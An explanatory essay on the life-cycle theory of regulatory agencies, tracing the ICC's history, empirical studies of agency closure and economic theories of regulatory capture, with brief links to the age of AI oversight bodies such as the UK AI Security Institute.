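# How regulatory agencies age, and what that predicts for AI oversight bodies

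## What does the life-cycle theory say about regulatory agencies?

According to the life-cycle theory, regulatory agencies pass through predictable stages, from an energetic youth to a passive old age in which they mostly protect the industry they oversee. American scholars developed the theory in the 1950s and 1960s, largely from the history of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railways. *The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington, 1952) described that agency's decline (marasmus is a wasting disease). *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (Bernstein, 1955) gave the theory its standard form, with four stages: gestation, youth, maturity and old age. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) extended the idea to bureaucracies of every kind.

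The theory is newly relevant because governments have begun to set up bodies to test advanced AI, and those bodies are only a few years old. It is unclear whether age itself makes agencies decline, since changes in politics, thin budgets and accidents can produce the same decline or reverse it.

### Regulators, commissions and advisers

A regulator turns a law into daily supervision. Its officials write the detailed rules firms must follow, license firms or products to enter a market, inspect firms, and punish breaches with fines, orders or the loss of a licence. Railway and electricity regulators have also controlled prices because a farmer served by only one railway, for example, can't switch to another.

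An independent commission is a regulator led by several people who do not answer to a minister. According to American Heritage's *The Regulatory Agencies* (1977), the ICC set the American pattern. The president appointed its five commissioners to staggered six-year terms, and none of them answered to a member of the cabinet. They made rules as a legislature does, judged the fairness of railway rates as a court does and, once Congress had given them the power, enforced their decisions as an executive does. Reformers wanted that mixture of powers. Zellner, in *The Behavior of Regulatory Commissions*, a doctoral study of Virginia's state regulator, lists the advantages they hoped for: rules that could keep pace with the economy, growing expertise, distance from politics, and the freedom to open an investigation without waiting for somebody to sue. Commissions were only partly removed from politics,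 because the executive still drafted their budgets and the legislature still voted the money. They therefore needed supporters at every budget, and most of the life-cycle theory follows from that dependence.

Some oversight bodies cannot order anyone to do anything. They test, investigate, publish and advise, and they have influence only if somebody with power listens. In 1869 Massachusetts set up a Board of Railroad Commissioners. Its best-known member, Charles Francis Adams Jr., avoided lawsuits and spent at least half his time studying the railways and writing about them. The state legislature usually followed the board's recommendations, so a railway that ignored his advice could expect it to become law. Virginia's commission of 1877 also had power only to supervise and recommend, but there the railways had enough influence over the legislature to block every attempt to strengthen it.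 Zellner concludes that the commission could only benefit the railways. The British government's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 to test and study advanced AI, is also an advisory body, not a regulator.

Four terms are common in arguments about ageing regulators, and Huntington's history of the ICC has an example of each. Regulatory capture is a lasting bias in a regulator's decisions towards the industry it oversees and away from its public purpose. From 1924 to 1929, for example, the ICC held freight rates at about 165 per cent of their 1913 level, while wholesale prices had fallen back to about 140 per cent. Ossification is the slowing of rule-making until an agency can hardly issue or update rules. The ICC came close to this when it long delayed dealing with the outdated system that sorted freight into price classes. Mission drift is a change in what an agency works on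 or for whom, with or without a change in its legal mandate. The ICC began by protecting farmers and merchants from high railway charges, but by 1932 its commissioners were backing controls on lorry charges, although they admitted that the demand came chiefly from railways that wanted minimum prices for their competitors. Vigilance is an agency's readiness to find, publish and act on problems that the firms it oversees would rather leave alone, as when the ICC refused the railways' first general request for higher rates in 1911.

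### Bernstein's four stages

Gestation begins when organised groups start to press for a law, and it can take a long time. Congress passed the act that created the ICC nearly twenty years after the first bill for federal railway regulation. The groups pressing for the law supply the political support, but the resulting mandate is usually unclear, so the first commissioners must decide what their agency is for. They also do not know whether the courts will uphold their decisions. In Zellner's summary of the theory, they therefore protect themselves with strict judicial procedures, and nobody presses them to settle on particular goals or techniques. The agency thus has strict procedures and a vague purpose from the start, although critics later blame both on old age.

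In its youth, an agency has what Bernstein called "an aggressive, crusading spirit". The public is still watching, and commissioners who want its respect open cases on their own initiative and try new methods. The industry treats them as opponents. This stage ends gradually as the abuses that led to the agency's founding drop out of the news, sometimes because the agency has dealt with the worst of them, and the people who demanded action stop campaigning.

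In maturity, the agency loses its drive. The public has lost interest, so the commissioners find it hard to keep their appropriation without the regulated industry's help, and harder still to gain new powers or a larger budget. Staff numbers shrink, and officials shift their energy from the industry to the legislature's appropriations committees. Cases follow standard procedure, and dealings with the firms become routine. This can happen without bribery or bad faith, because only the firms are still involved with the agency's work.

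An agency enters old age when its main business becomes keeping things as they are. Work piles up, and budget cuts prevent it from hiring anyone to clear the backlog. This stage can last any length of time. The legislature may eventually replace the agency, but more often it passes a law that extends the agency's jurisdiction to a newly discovered problem. The law brings a bigger budget and perhaps a new division, and the life cycle starts again.

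The theory is hard to test because it allows a new law to restart an agency's life cycle. The stages have no fixed length, and a burst of energy in a sixty-year-old agency can always count as a second youth if it can be attributed to a recent statute. A fair test has to specify in advance which laws restart the cycle.

### The ICC as the model case

The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) broadly fits the life-cycle theory but departs from it in the details. Farmers and merchants who paid the freight bills pushed Congress to act after the Supreme Court struck down the states' attempts to control the railways. Yet the ICC was weak at first. According to Huntington, the railways and the courts hampered almost everything it tried for two decades. Its best years followed the Hepburn Act of 1906, which gave it the power to set maximum rates. After refusing general rate increases in 1911, the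 commissioners continued to reject them or grant a small fraction of what the railways asked. They held out through 1917, although wholesale prices had been soaring since 1916. This was the only period in which the ICC used its right to appoint its own special counsel in general rate cases.

By then the agency was twenty to thirty years old, old enough that it might already have been settling into maturity. Bernstein's theory can explain this, since a new law restarts the cycle, but the years after 1906 are at least as good evidence that legal powers and a sympathetic president make a regulator vigorous.

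Around 1920, as its old supporters drifted away, the ICC turned to the railways for support. Huntington gave several reasons for the change. The ICC had cured the worst abuses, so merchants lost interest. Farmers lost political influence as the cities grew. Harding and Coolidge did not share Theodore Roosevelt's and Wilson's desire to restrain business. The railways had also decided that they could tolerate regulation. Richard Olney, a railway lawyer and later US attorney general, had forecast in the 1890s that the commission would serve as "a sort of barrier" between the railways and the public and would shield the companies from hasty laws.

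In return, the railways gave the ICC political support. They praised it at congressional hearings, opposed every plan to put it under the executive, and lobbied Congress to extend its control to lorries (granted in 1935) and barges (granted in 1940). In 1950 the president sent Congress near-identical plans to reorganise six commissions. Railway witnesses crowded the hearings on the ICC's plan, and the Senate rejected it by 66 votes to 13. Five days later, similar votes to reject the plans for the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Power Commission failed.

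The ICC returned the railways' support by approving favorable rates. After 1926 it never again refused a general increase outright, at least up to the time Huntington was writing. By 1932 wholesale prices had fallen more than 30 per cent from their 1929 level, while freight rates had risen slightly. Between June 1946 and September 1951 the ICC approved ten general increases, which together added 67.6 per cent to basic freight rates. The strongest evidence is the change in how it responded to inflation. During the First World War the commissioners let the railways' costs run ahead of their rates for nearly two years, but after the Second they raised rates almost as fast as prices rose.

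Congress, though, had instructed the ICC in the Transportation Act of 1920 to set rates that would earn the railway industry as a whole a fair return on its capital, so some of the gap between rates and prices resulted from the law and cannot count as capture. Huntington's case is stronger for the later years. In 1940 Congress called for fair and impartial regulation of every mode of transport, but the ICC kept favouring the railways. In March 1946 two federal maritime agencies asked it to investigate the railway rates that were hindering the revival of coastal shipping. The investigation took nine months to start, and Huntington thought its results virtually inconsequential. The coastal fleet shrank from 235 vessels in 1939 to 78 ten years later, although the war caused much of that decline.

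Huntington attributed the ICC's decline to a failure to adapt, rather than to its age or even to the railways having won it over. In his view, an agency stays healthy as long as its sources of support match the real balance of political forces, so switching from farmers to railways in the 1920s was a successful adaptation that kept the ICC strong for a generation. It began to decline when lorries, barges and aircraft took the railways' business and it failed to make a second switch. Its staff fell from about 2,280 to 2,160 between the 1947 and 1950 financial years. The Supreme Court upheld it in about 93 per cent of cases in the late 1930s and 74 per cent in the late 1940s. Huntington wanted Congress to abolish it as an independent agency and divide its regulatory work among three commissions, for rail, water and road, inside the Department of Commerce. A critic named Williams attacked the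 plan the following year, but Huntington pointed out in *The ICC Re-Examined* that Williams objected to the Department of Commerce and did not defend the ICC's existence as such.

### Downs on ageing bureaus

Downs described a similar life cycle, but he started from the motives of officials in bureaus. He defined a bureau as any large organisation whose full-time staff are hired and promoted on performance and whose output is not priced by a market. His examples included the Catholic Church, the University of California and the Chinese Communist army. He assumed that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time, and sorted them by motive. Climbers want power, income and prestige. Conservers want to keep what they have, so they resist change. Zealots are loyal to a narrow cause, advocates to a whole organisation, and statesmen to society at large.

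Zealots with a new idea often start new bureaus. Other bureaus split off from an existing one, form around a charismatic leader's followers, or are created because a powerful group wants them. Downs argued that as a bureau ages, its rules multiply, its inertia grows, and its officials care less about doing the job well and more about keeping the organisation going. He saw the rules and inertia as rational rather than lazy. Changing a large organisation's habits takes so much effort that it makes sense to refuse most proposals for change, and extensive rules help thousands of people coordinate. Older bureaus also learn to work more efficiently, though retellings of the theory rarely mention this.

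Downs's theory describes ageing in all bureaus, from armies to railway commissions, and gives regulated industries no role. It therefore offers reasons to expect any old bureau to become rigid, but none to expect capture. Downs and Bernstein also disagreed about size. Bernstein expected an old agency to have a backlog and no money to clear it, whereas Downs expected ageing bureaus to expand the scope of their functions. Anyone who measures ageing by budgets should decide beforehand which prediction they are testing.

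*Inside Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1967), the book-length version, added that to survive, a bureau must keep showing that its services are worthwhile to some group with influence over its money. For a regulator, the most attentive such group is often the regulated industry. Downs's argument agrees with Huntington's here, and it suggests that capture may be one way agencies survive.

### Three claims that can come apart

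Summaries of the theory tend to merge three separate claims: that old agencies serve their industries, that they are rigid, and that they survive anyway. The ICC shows why the distinction matters. After 1946 it was quick to raise railway rates but slow to investigate the shipping lines' complaints, whereas an agency that was simply rigid would have been slow at both.

The claim about capture needs evidence from an agency's decisions, because friendly relations with industry prove little. Bernstein himself was making this point by 1961, in *The Regulatory Process*. He noted that the government scientists who licensed vaccines at the National Institutes of Health worked mostly by discussion with a few manufacturers, with little or no litigation. He judged them more effective than the Food and Drug Administration, partly because they supervised a few producers while the Food and Drug Administration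 policed distribution across thousands of firms. He also thought that the interests of agency and firm are close in safety work, because no company wants to sell an unsafe vaccine or build an unsafe nuclear reactor. That overstates the agreement a little, since a company may want a reactor only as safe as it can afford, but a safety regulator and its industry can still agree on a great deal without capture. American Heritage objected to the word "capture" because one captures enemies, and the interests of an industry and the public are almost never exact opposites.

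A regulator that favoured its industry from the day it opened would count against the theory that ageing causes capture, because age could not be the cause. So would an old regulator that turned back towards the public. Weingast (1978) models such a reversal without giving age any role. In the model, producers dominate an agency while voters ignore the issue, and the agency revives once the issue starts to decide votes again.

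In a later article, Bernstein wrote that the belief that regulated firms capture their regulators "gains some credence partly by repetition", and that scholars had rarely studied in depth what the firms actually did to an agency. He also sorted regulation into seven types, including control of public utilities, protection of safety, and supervision of banks. Much of the theory comes from the ICC, which regulated prices, so the ICC's history cannot show whether the pattern also applies to agencies that guard against accidents.

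The claim that agencies grow rigid with age would look doubtful if old agencies rewrote their rules and adopted new techniques about as fast as young ones. But age is hard to separate from other things that grow with it. Huntington quoted a government staff study which found that the ICC's procedures had become more formal as its workload increased, the lawyers who practised before it organised themselves, and its traditions built up. Only the build-up of traditions is strictly ageing. Congress can also make every agency more rigid at once, as it did in 1946 when it prescribed standard procedures for all of them in the Administrative Procedure Act. A useful comparison is therefore between agencies of different ages under the same law.

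The founders of the theory disagreed about survival. Downs held that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die", which Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, describe as the conventional wisdom. Huntington thought that an agency serving one shrinking industry must eventually give way to others. A count of closures by age would decide between them if it showed that old agencies close at least as often as young ones. The ICC lasted four decades after Huntington's forecast, until the end of 1995, when a smaller Surface Transportation Board took over its railway work. Stone and Landry, in *Sunsetting the ICC*, ask whether it really died or only changed its name, and anyone who counts agency deaths has to answer that question case by case.

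## Do agencies weaken or disappear as they get older?

Direct tests give the life-cycle theory little support. Two studies from 1978 compared regulators' behaviour with Bernstein's stages, and neither found that regulators declined with age. Most later researchers counted closures instead, because a closure, unlike a loss of zeal, has a date. Their counts show that American agencies close much more often than Downs supposed, and that politics and legal form affect the risk of closure more clearly than age does.

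### Behaviour at different ages

Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, followed eight regulatory agencies over their entire lifetimes. If Bernstein was right, they should have lost political support, been captured by the industries they regulated, and become more rigid as they aged. The agencies did not necessarily lose support, and they became neither more captured nor more rigid.

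Following each agency from its founding allows a comparison with its younger self, which regulated the same industry under much of the same law. Comparing the ICC with a newly founded regulator in a single year would mix the effect of age with the differences between railways and another industry, and between an 1887 law and a modern one. Eight agencies are enough to disprove a fixed sequence of stages, since that takes only a few exceptions, but too few to rule out a mild tendency towards decline, which might be clear in a sample of fifty.

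Weingast's thesis, dated the same year, set his own model against two rivals. One was the life-cycle theory. The other was a theory popular among economists, which he called cartel-by-design. It holds that an industry seeks regulation to escape competition, so the agency serves the industry from the start. Both theories predict that an old agency will serve its industry, so evidence from an agency's later years cannot distinguish between them. Weingast criticised the economist George Stigler for relying on such evidence. Stigler had shown that the ICC protected the railways from lorries in the 1920s and 1930s, and he took this as support for cartel-by-design. But the ICC was more than thirty years old by then, so Bernstein would have predicted the same behaviour.

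Weingast used an agency's budget to infer whom Congress wanted it to help at each point in its life. He argued that an agency always spends more to benefit scattered consumers than to benefit an organised industry. (An industry presumably brings its own lawyers and figures, while an agency acting for consumers has to pay for its own.) He applied the test to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the Federal Trade Commission, the Food and Drug Administration, and the two nuclear regulators, the Atomic Energy Commission and its successor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. His model, in which agencies revive when voters start to care again, fitted every case except the Food and Drug Administration, which neither rival model fitted either. He called the results tentative but thought they ruled out both rivals.

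That verdict is too strong for Weingast's evidence. He had three years of budgets for the Consumer Product Safety Commission and five for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, both new agencies. Those budgets can show whether an agency begins by serving consumers, which bears on cartel-by-design, but not what happens as it ages. The Federal Trade Commission is the useful case because Weingast's figures for it cover 1964 to 1976, when it was fifty to sixty-two years old. A revival at that age contradicts the life-cycle theory as Weingast described it, in which decline is never reversed. But Bernstein had allowed that a new statute could start the cycle again, and Congress widened the commission's powers in 1975.

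His argument about money has lasted better than his budget tables. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Regulation, 1982) applied it to the Federal Trade Commission, and described how the subcommittees that approve agencies' budgets reward them for serving the constituents of members of Congress. If that is right, an agency that seems to be ageing may be responding to a Congress that has lost interest, and even a sixty-year-old agency will look young if Congress is interested in its work.

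### How often agencies close

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman published the first systematic count of agency closures in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of the 175 agencies inside American executive departments in 1923, he found that 148 still existed in 1973.

Later writers have confused the base of that count. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reports 27 closures out of 421 agencies, which would be a loss of 6 per cent. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, put the loss at 15 per cent, which agrees with 27 out of 175. The figure of 421 covers agencies that existed at either date. Most of them began after 1923 and were listed only because they still existed in 1973, so they could not have been counted as closed.

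Of the 175 agencies in the smaller base, 148 survived the fifty years, a share of 0.846. The fiftieth root of 0.846 is 0.9967, so about 0.33 per cent of the agencies closed in an average year, or one in 300.

That number overstates how durable government agencies are. Kaufman listed agencies at only two dates, so an agency that Congress created in 1933 and closed in 1943 appears on neither list. The agencies on his 1923 list had already survived their early years, and many performed core functions that no government is likely to drop. He also left out independent agencies, which may be more fragile than bureaus inside a cabinet department. Kaufman conceded that his selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity".

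Lewis removed most of these biases by tracking agencies from their creation. He used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. His article gives the share as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure given in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's report on his work. The agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, which makes 3.8 closures per hundred agency-years, more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

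How often agencies die depends on what counts as a death. Lewis excluded agencies that only changed their name or moved whole into a larger one, but he counted any agency that changed its name, its place in government and its functions all at once, even if its staff carried on some of the old work. The Council on Economic Policy, for example, began in 1973 and was absorbed by the Economic Policy Board a year later. Some of his 251 deaths are reshuffles of this kind, so the government stopped doing something in fewer than 251 cases.

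Two further studies, by overlapping teams, imply closure rates between Kaufman's and Lewis's. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) followed the 63 federal organisations created between 1933 and 1936 as part of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme against the Depression. Only 16 still existed in 2007. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) followed 142 independent agencies from 1933 to 2011 and found that 74 had ended. The table divides each study's closures by its agency-years, except for Kaufman's, where it uses the rate worked out above.

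| Study | Agencies | Ended | Closures per 100 agency-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 in executive departments, 1923–73 | 27 | 0.3 |
| Boin and colleagues | 142 independent agencies, 1933–2011 | 74 | 1.5 |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal organisations, to 2007 | 47 | 2.5 |
| Lewis | 426 created 1946–97 | 251 | 3.8 |

The rates differ mainly because the samples contain different shares of young agencies. Lewis followed every agency from its first year and none for longer than 52 years, so his total includes many years from young agencies. The 63 New Deal organisations show how much youth matters, since nineteen lasted five years or less, twenty lasted at least fifty, and few died in middle age.

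Lewis, who was mainly interested in politics, expected each agency's opponents, having failed to prevent its creation, to close it when they came to power. An agency's yearly risk of closure was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office at its founding. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both the House and the presidency as it was under divided government, since no defender was in a position to block the closure. When unified control passed from one party to the other, the risk rose by 236 per cent. Agencies based on a statute were about half as likely to close in a given year as those created by presidential or departmental order.

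The New Deal organisations do not fit this account well. A Democratic president and Congress closed 83 per cent of those that died, although Democrats had created them. Many had been set up for an emergency that had ended. Ronald Reagan, who had promised to cut back the bureaucracy, closed none. Lewis's result is an average over five decades, and political hostility is only one of several things that can end an agency.

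### The risk of closure at each age

Downs's claim that older bureaus are less likely to die implies that the risk of closure is highest in the first year and falls every year after that, as the agency builds ties to groups that will defend it. Theorists of agency design had implied the reverse, that the risk starts low because a coalition protects its new agency as well as it can, then rises as the coalition breaks up. Carpenter and Lewis argued that both were wrong, because politicians need time to learn what sort of agency they have created.

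In their model, each agency has a hidden rate of defecting, meaning that it acts against the wishes of the politicians who created it, and a hidden rate of failing at something both sides wanted done. Politicians know how an average agency performs, but they don't know the rates of a particular one. Newspapers seldom report that an agency is doing its job, so politicians learn from scandals, accidents and bad headlines, which are rare.

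Carpenter and Lewis treated these events as a Poisson process, the standard description of rare events that occur independently at a steady average rate. If an agency fails at a rate of φ times a year, the chance of exactly k failures in t years is

e^(−φt) × (φt)^k ÷ k!

An example with invented numbers shows why learning is slow. Suppose that a bad agency fails once every five years on average (φ = 0.2) and a good one once every twenty (φ = 0.05). The bad agency has a 67 per cent chance of getting through its first two years without a failure, and the good one has a 90 per cent chance, so politicians learn very little from two clean years. Over ten years the chances fall to 14 and 61 per cent, so they do learn something from a clean record of that length.

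Each failure or defection has a cost, which varies from case to case. The politicians in effect keep a running account, S, which is the total cost of everything that has gone wrong, Z, minus what an average agency would have cost by the same age. If an average agency costs λ a year, then at age t (leaving out a constant for the starting point)

S(t) = Z(t) − λt

Politicians close the agency the first time S rises above a threshold, which is the cost of closing it plus an extra amount. The extra amount is there because closure is practically irreversible, and a politician who waits another year may learn that the agency was only unlucky. Politicians should therefore tolerate an agency for some time after the gains from closing it exceed the costs.

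A second invented example shows how, on this account, quiet years protect an older agency. Suppose an average agency costs one unit a year, and the threshold for closing an agency is six units above the average total for its age. An agency with a scandal costing five units in its second year and another costing six in its fourth is at 11 − 4 = 7, and closes. If the same scandals come in its twelfth and fourteenth years, after a quiet decade, it is at 11 − 14 = −3, and survives.

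Across many agencies, this makes the risk of closure rise and then fall with age. The risk starts near zero because nothing has gone wrong yet. It rises as the worst agencies accumulate losses, then falls once most of them have closed and those that remain have long records of ordinary performance. Some agencies never reach the threshold for closure.

Carpenter and Lewis tested this on a cleaned version of Lewis's data, with 398 agencies, of which 227 had closed. They fitted a statistical model in which one parameter sets how the risk of closure changes with age. A value above one would mean the steady fall that Downs predicted, and a value below one would mean that the risk rises and then falls. The estimate was 0.74, with a standard error of 0.05, which is clear evidence against a steady fall. The age at which the risk peaks is much less certain. They put it at five years in their abstract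 and twelve in their conclusion.

They also estimated the risk separately for each year of age, which requires fewer assumptions about how risk changes as agencies get older. Other things being equal, an agency's odds of closing were about twice as high in its fifth year as in its first. That difference is barely significant at the 10 per cent level, so the evidence for an early rise is weaker than the overall curve suggests. The evidence for a fall after year five is stronger at some ages, such as nine, ten and thirteen, but the estimates for eighteen and nineteen are back near the peak. The data support a period of high risk somewhere between the second year and the twelfth, a range that includes the present age of the British AI Security Institute.

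Agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was large, even though politicians usually justify closures as savings. Agencies under steady federal deficits were over fifteen percentage points more likely to survive for fifty years than those under steady surpluses. Closing an agency costs money at first, for severance, relocation and favours to win over its defenders, and someone else usually has to take over the work and pay for it.

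Carpenter and Lewis found the hump in closure risk that their model predicts, but they did not test whether learning produces it. The model implies that closures should follow soon after visible failures, and they suggested collecting data on scandals and hearings to test this later. They did check whether the hump arises because a founding coalition takes a few years to lose power, and it remained after they controlled for changes of party. They could not check whether it arises because agencies are cheap to run at first and grow more expensive, so that politicians close the bad ones only when their costs peak. They mention one closure that fits the learning explanation well, that of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which Congress abolished in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis had made its failure obvious.

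### Design, adaptation and crowding

The New Deal sample is useful for testing how design affects lifespan because all 63 organisations began in the same economic crisis, under the same president and a Congress of the same party. Boin and colleagues compared their average lifespans up to 2007. The 25 organisations based on a law averaged 36.9 years, and the others 22.8. Those outside the existing bureaucracy averaged 35.9 years, and those inside it 22.8. Organisations headed by a board or commission averaged 33.7 years, and those without one 23.6. The eight that the president or a department had created by order averaged 8.5 years.

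These gaps are large and in the direction Lewis's results suggest, but they are simple averages, and the features overlap. When Congress intends to keep a body, it is likely to give it a statute, a board and a separate existence all together. Eight organisations for relief of the unemployed and the poor lasted an average of 8.1 years, but they probably ended because the need for relief had largely gone, not because of their legal form. The study concluded that design does affect survival, but that its effects change over an organisation's life, so a feature that protects an agency in its first decade may not protect it in its fifth.

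Downs thought that a bureau survives if it can take on new work before its old work ends. Huntington similarly explained the ICC's troubles by its failure to find new supporters. Organisational ecologists, who study populations of organisations as biologists study species, argue almost the opposite. They have found that organisations that reinvent themselves are often more likely to disappear, because change takes resources, usually comes too late, and damages a reputation for reliability.

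To test both claims, Boin and colleagues read the *Government Manual* entries for each of the 142 independent agencies year by year and recorded every purpose added to or removed from an agency's stated mission. They counted 1,029 minor changes, in which one purpose came or went, and 153 major ones, in which two or more did. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, and thirteen changed it at least twenty times. This fits poorly with the idea that agencies generally become rigid, although an agency's stated mission can change without its work changing, and vice versa.

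Changing its mission did not clearly make an agency more or less likely to survive, but the timing of the change seemed to matter a great deal. Agencies that changed their mission in the year before Congress passed a law affecting them had about seven times the normal risk of closing. For changes up to two years before the law, the risk was about four times normal. Agencies that changed their mission within two years after the law had a much lower risk than normal. The authors concluded that it is safer to wait for instructions than to anticipate them.

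That lesson rests on few cases. Changes made in the year before a law occurred in only about 1 per cent of the 4,885 agency-years, or roughly fifty times. An agency already in trouble may also rewrite its mission to try to save itself, and the law that follows may be part of closing it. Its closure would then have little to do with having moved too early. Agencies in the smallest quarter by budget were also about three times as likely to close as the rest, and a clause setting an end date multiplied the risk by about two and a half.

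Crowding is the third possibility. Ecologists argue that any environment can support only so many organisations of one type, so when similar bodies multiply, they compete for the same money and some of them close. A further test on the same 142 agencies found that crowding affects survival, and that adding it to design and adaptation explains survival better than those two alone. Lewis had used a cruder measure of competition, the number of agencies the whole government gained each year, and found that closures were rarer when government was growing. Both results can be true, because a general expansion may bring money for every agency while a second agency doing nearly the same job still threatens the first.

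### How the CAB and the ICC ended

The best-known closures of old American regulators are those of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1985 and the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995. Lewis cites both as obvious exceptions to the belief that agencies live forever, but neither is in his data because Congress founded both before 1946.

Congress set up the CAB's predecessor in 1938 to control which airlines flew which routes and what fares they charged. Over the next forty years, the regulator admitted no new airline to the group of large carriers that flew the main national routes. By the early 1970s many economists were arguing that the controls kept fares high. They cited airlines that flew only within California or Texas, outside the board's control, and charged much less. Senate hearings led by Edward Kennedy in 1975 brought the argument to a wider public. In 1977 President Carter appointed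 an economist, Alfred Kahn, to chair the board, and Kahn began to loosen the controls. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed the board's powers in steps and set a date for its closure. At the start of 1985 its remaining duties passed to other departments, mainly the Department of Transportation.

The ICC declined more slowly. Congress loosened its regulation of the railways in 1976 and again in 1980, when it also opened the lorry business to more competition. The commission's duties and staff shrank over its last fifteen years. A Republican Congress and a Democratic president then abolished it and gave its remaining work to the Surface Transportation Board, inside the same Department of Transportation. Carpenter and Lewis mention the ICC and the CAB as agencies that budget cuts may have effectively ended before they were legally abolished, so the official end dates are probably too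 late for both.

Age explains these endings poorly. The CAB was forty when it lost its main powers and the ICC was ninety-three, yet Congress acted against them within two years of each other. Both agencies controlled prices and entry to a market, a kind of regulation that economists of both parties had turned against by then. The regulator of aviation safety, in the same industry as the CAB, survived. A change of party doesn't explain the CAB's end either, because Democrats held the presidency and Congress both when it was created and when Congress voted to abolish it.

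Industry support also protected agencies less than Downs and Huntington had thought. Most of the large airlines opposed deregulation at first, and the lorry firms fought it hard. According to the life-cycle theory, this support should have kept both agencies going indefinitely, but it did not save them once voters and politicians had begun to connect regulation with high prices.

Ageing may still have played a part. The ICC had long protected carriers from competition, which gave the reformers much of their evidence, and a commission that had kept the trust of shippers might have found more defenders in 1980. This explanation is less convincing for the CAB, which refused to admit new airlines from its earliest years. That looks more like an agency designed to run a cartel than one that declined with age.

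Carpenter and Lewis can fit both closures into their model, since they say that the arrival of a better idea is also a rare event and would produce the same hump. But with that addition almost any closure fits the model, so the closures of two agencies, aged 47 and 108, are weak evidence for it.

### Survival, vigilance and era

None of the closure studies measures whether an agency did its job, and politicians may want to close an agency because it is vigilant. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics, a research body in the US Department of Agriculture, published cotton price forecasts that members of Congress disliked, and its survey of a Mississippi community angered Southern conservatives with its treatment of race. Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished the bureau in 1953. The ICC survived for decades with the railways' support, so it looks stronger than the bureau if strength is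 judged by survival alone.

In the learning model, each agency keeps the same rates of failure and defection throughout its life. The risk of closure falls with age only because politicians have already closed the bad agencies and have come to trust the others. So even a perfectly measured relation between age and survival would not show that individual agencies change as they get older. Comparisons of old regulators with young ones need the same caution, because the old ones are only those that survived.

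Age is also hard to separate from history. Agencies of different ages in the same year were founded at different times, and agencies founded at the same time reach each age in the same year. The New Deal study removes differences of founding period, but nearly every organisation in it reached its twentieth year under Eisenhower. In Lewis's data, every agency observed at the age of forty dated from 1957 or earlier and had the statutes and political allies of that time. If these agencies fared differently from younger ones, the reason could be their age or the period in which they were founded.

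## Why do regulators grow closer to the companies they oversee?

Explanations of regulatory capture differ over when it happens. Bernstein and Huntington described agencies that opposed their industries at first and protected them later, so they had to explain a gradual change. Economists who think agencies were designed from the start to run cartels for their industries see no gradual change to explain.

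### Regulation that serves industry from the start

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industries' benefit. A government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Cash is often the least attractive of these, because new firms would enter the industry to share it. The oil import quotas of the time cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and the benefit stayed with existing refiners. Voters put up with such schemes because each loses too little to justify the effort of learning about them. But if a politician refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to elect someone more obliging.

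Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Lorries threatened the railways most on short journeys, so he expected stricter limits in states where the average rail haul was short, and looser limits where many farmers owned lorries and where the roads were good. All three expectations held, and the three factors together accounted for half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel lorries, but only a quarter for six-wheel ones. Texas and Louisiana protected the railways more directly. They allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. These limits are evidence that an industry can win useful rules, but because they were state weight limits, they are little evidence of how a commission's decisions change over decades.

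George Stigler thought that economists who criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring the railways might as well criticise a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that lecturing the commissioners would achieve nothing, and that the commission's decisions would change only if its political support and the rewards its members could expect also changed.

Stigler's theory competes with the life-cycle theory because age plays no part in it. If the ICC had served the railways' interests from the start, its decisions in the 1910s and the 1930s should be similar, and they aren't. A defender of Stigler could reply that the merchants who shipped the freight were also an organised business interest, and that they had more influence than the railways until about 1920. But that would make the balance of pressure groups the explanation, which is close to Huntington's view.

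Firms may also come to like rules that they once resisted. Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, holds that a rule can make people safer and still protect large firms (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, for instance, and an established company can afford it more easily than a small one. The economist Kip Viscusi made a similar argument about American limits on cotton dust. Once the large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, presumably because the expense now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think he drew that conclusion too quickly. Rules also last because Congress finds them hard to change or because the public likes them.

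### Promises that depend on the future

When regulators grow closer to companies gradually, repeated dealing could be the cause. No court would enforce a contract that rewards an official for leniency, so a firm can only promise a reward, and it has a reason to keep that promise only if it expects to need leniency again.

A small illustration with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that leniency is worth v to the firm in every period, and that it costs the regulator c in effort, risk or bad conscience. After each lenient decision the firm is supposed to pay a reward, w. A firm that doesn't pay saves w today, but no regulator will trust it again, so it loses v − w in every later period. Let δ be the weight that the firm gives to the next period compared with the present one. It combines the firm's patience with the chance that the relationship will continue. The future gains are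 then worth

δ(v − w) + δ²(v − w) + … = δ(v − w) ÷ (1 − δ)

The firm keeps its promise if these gains are at least as large as w, which simplifies to w ≤ δv. The largest reward that it can credibly promise is therefore δv. A regulator will not accept less than c, so capture needs

c ≤ δv

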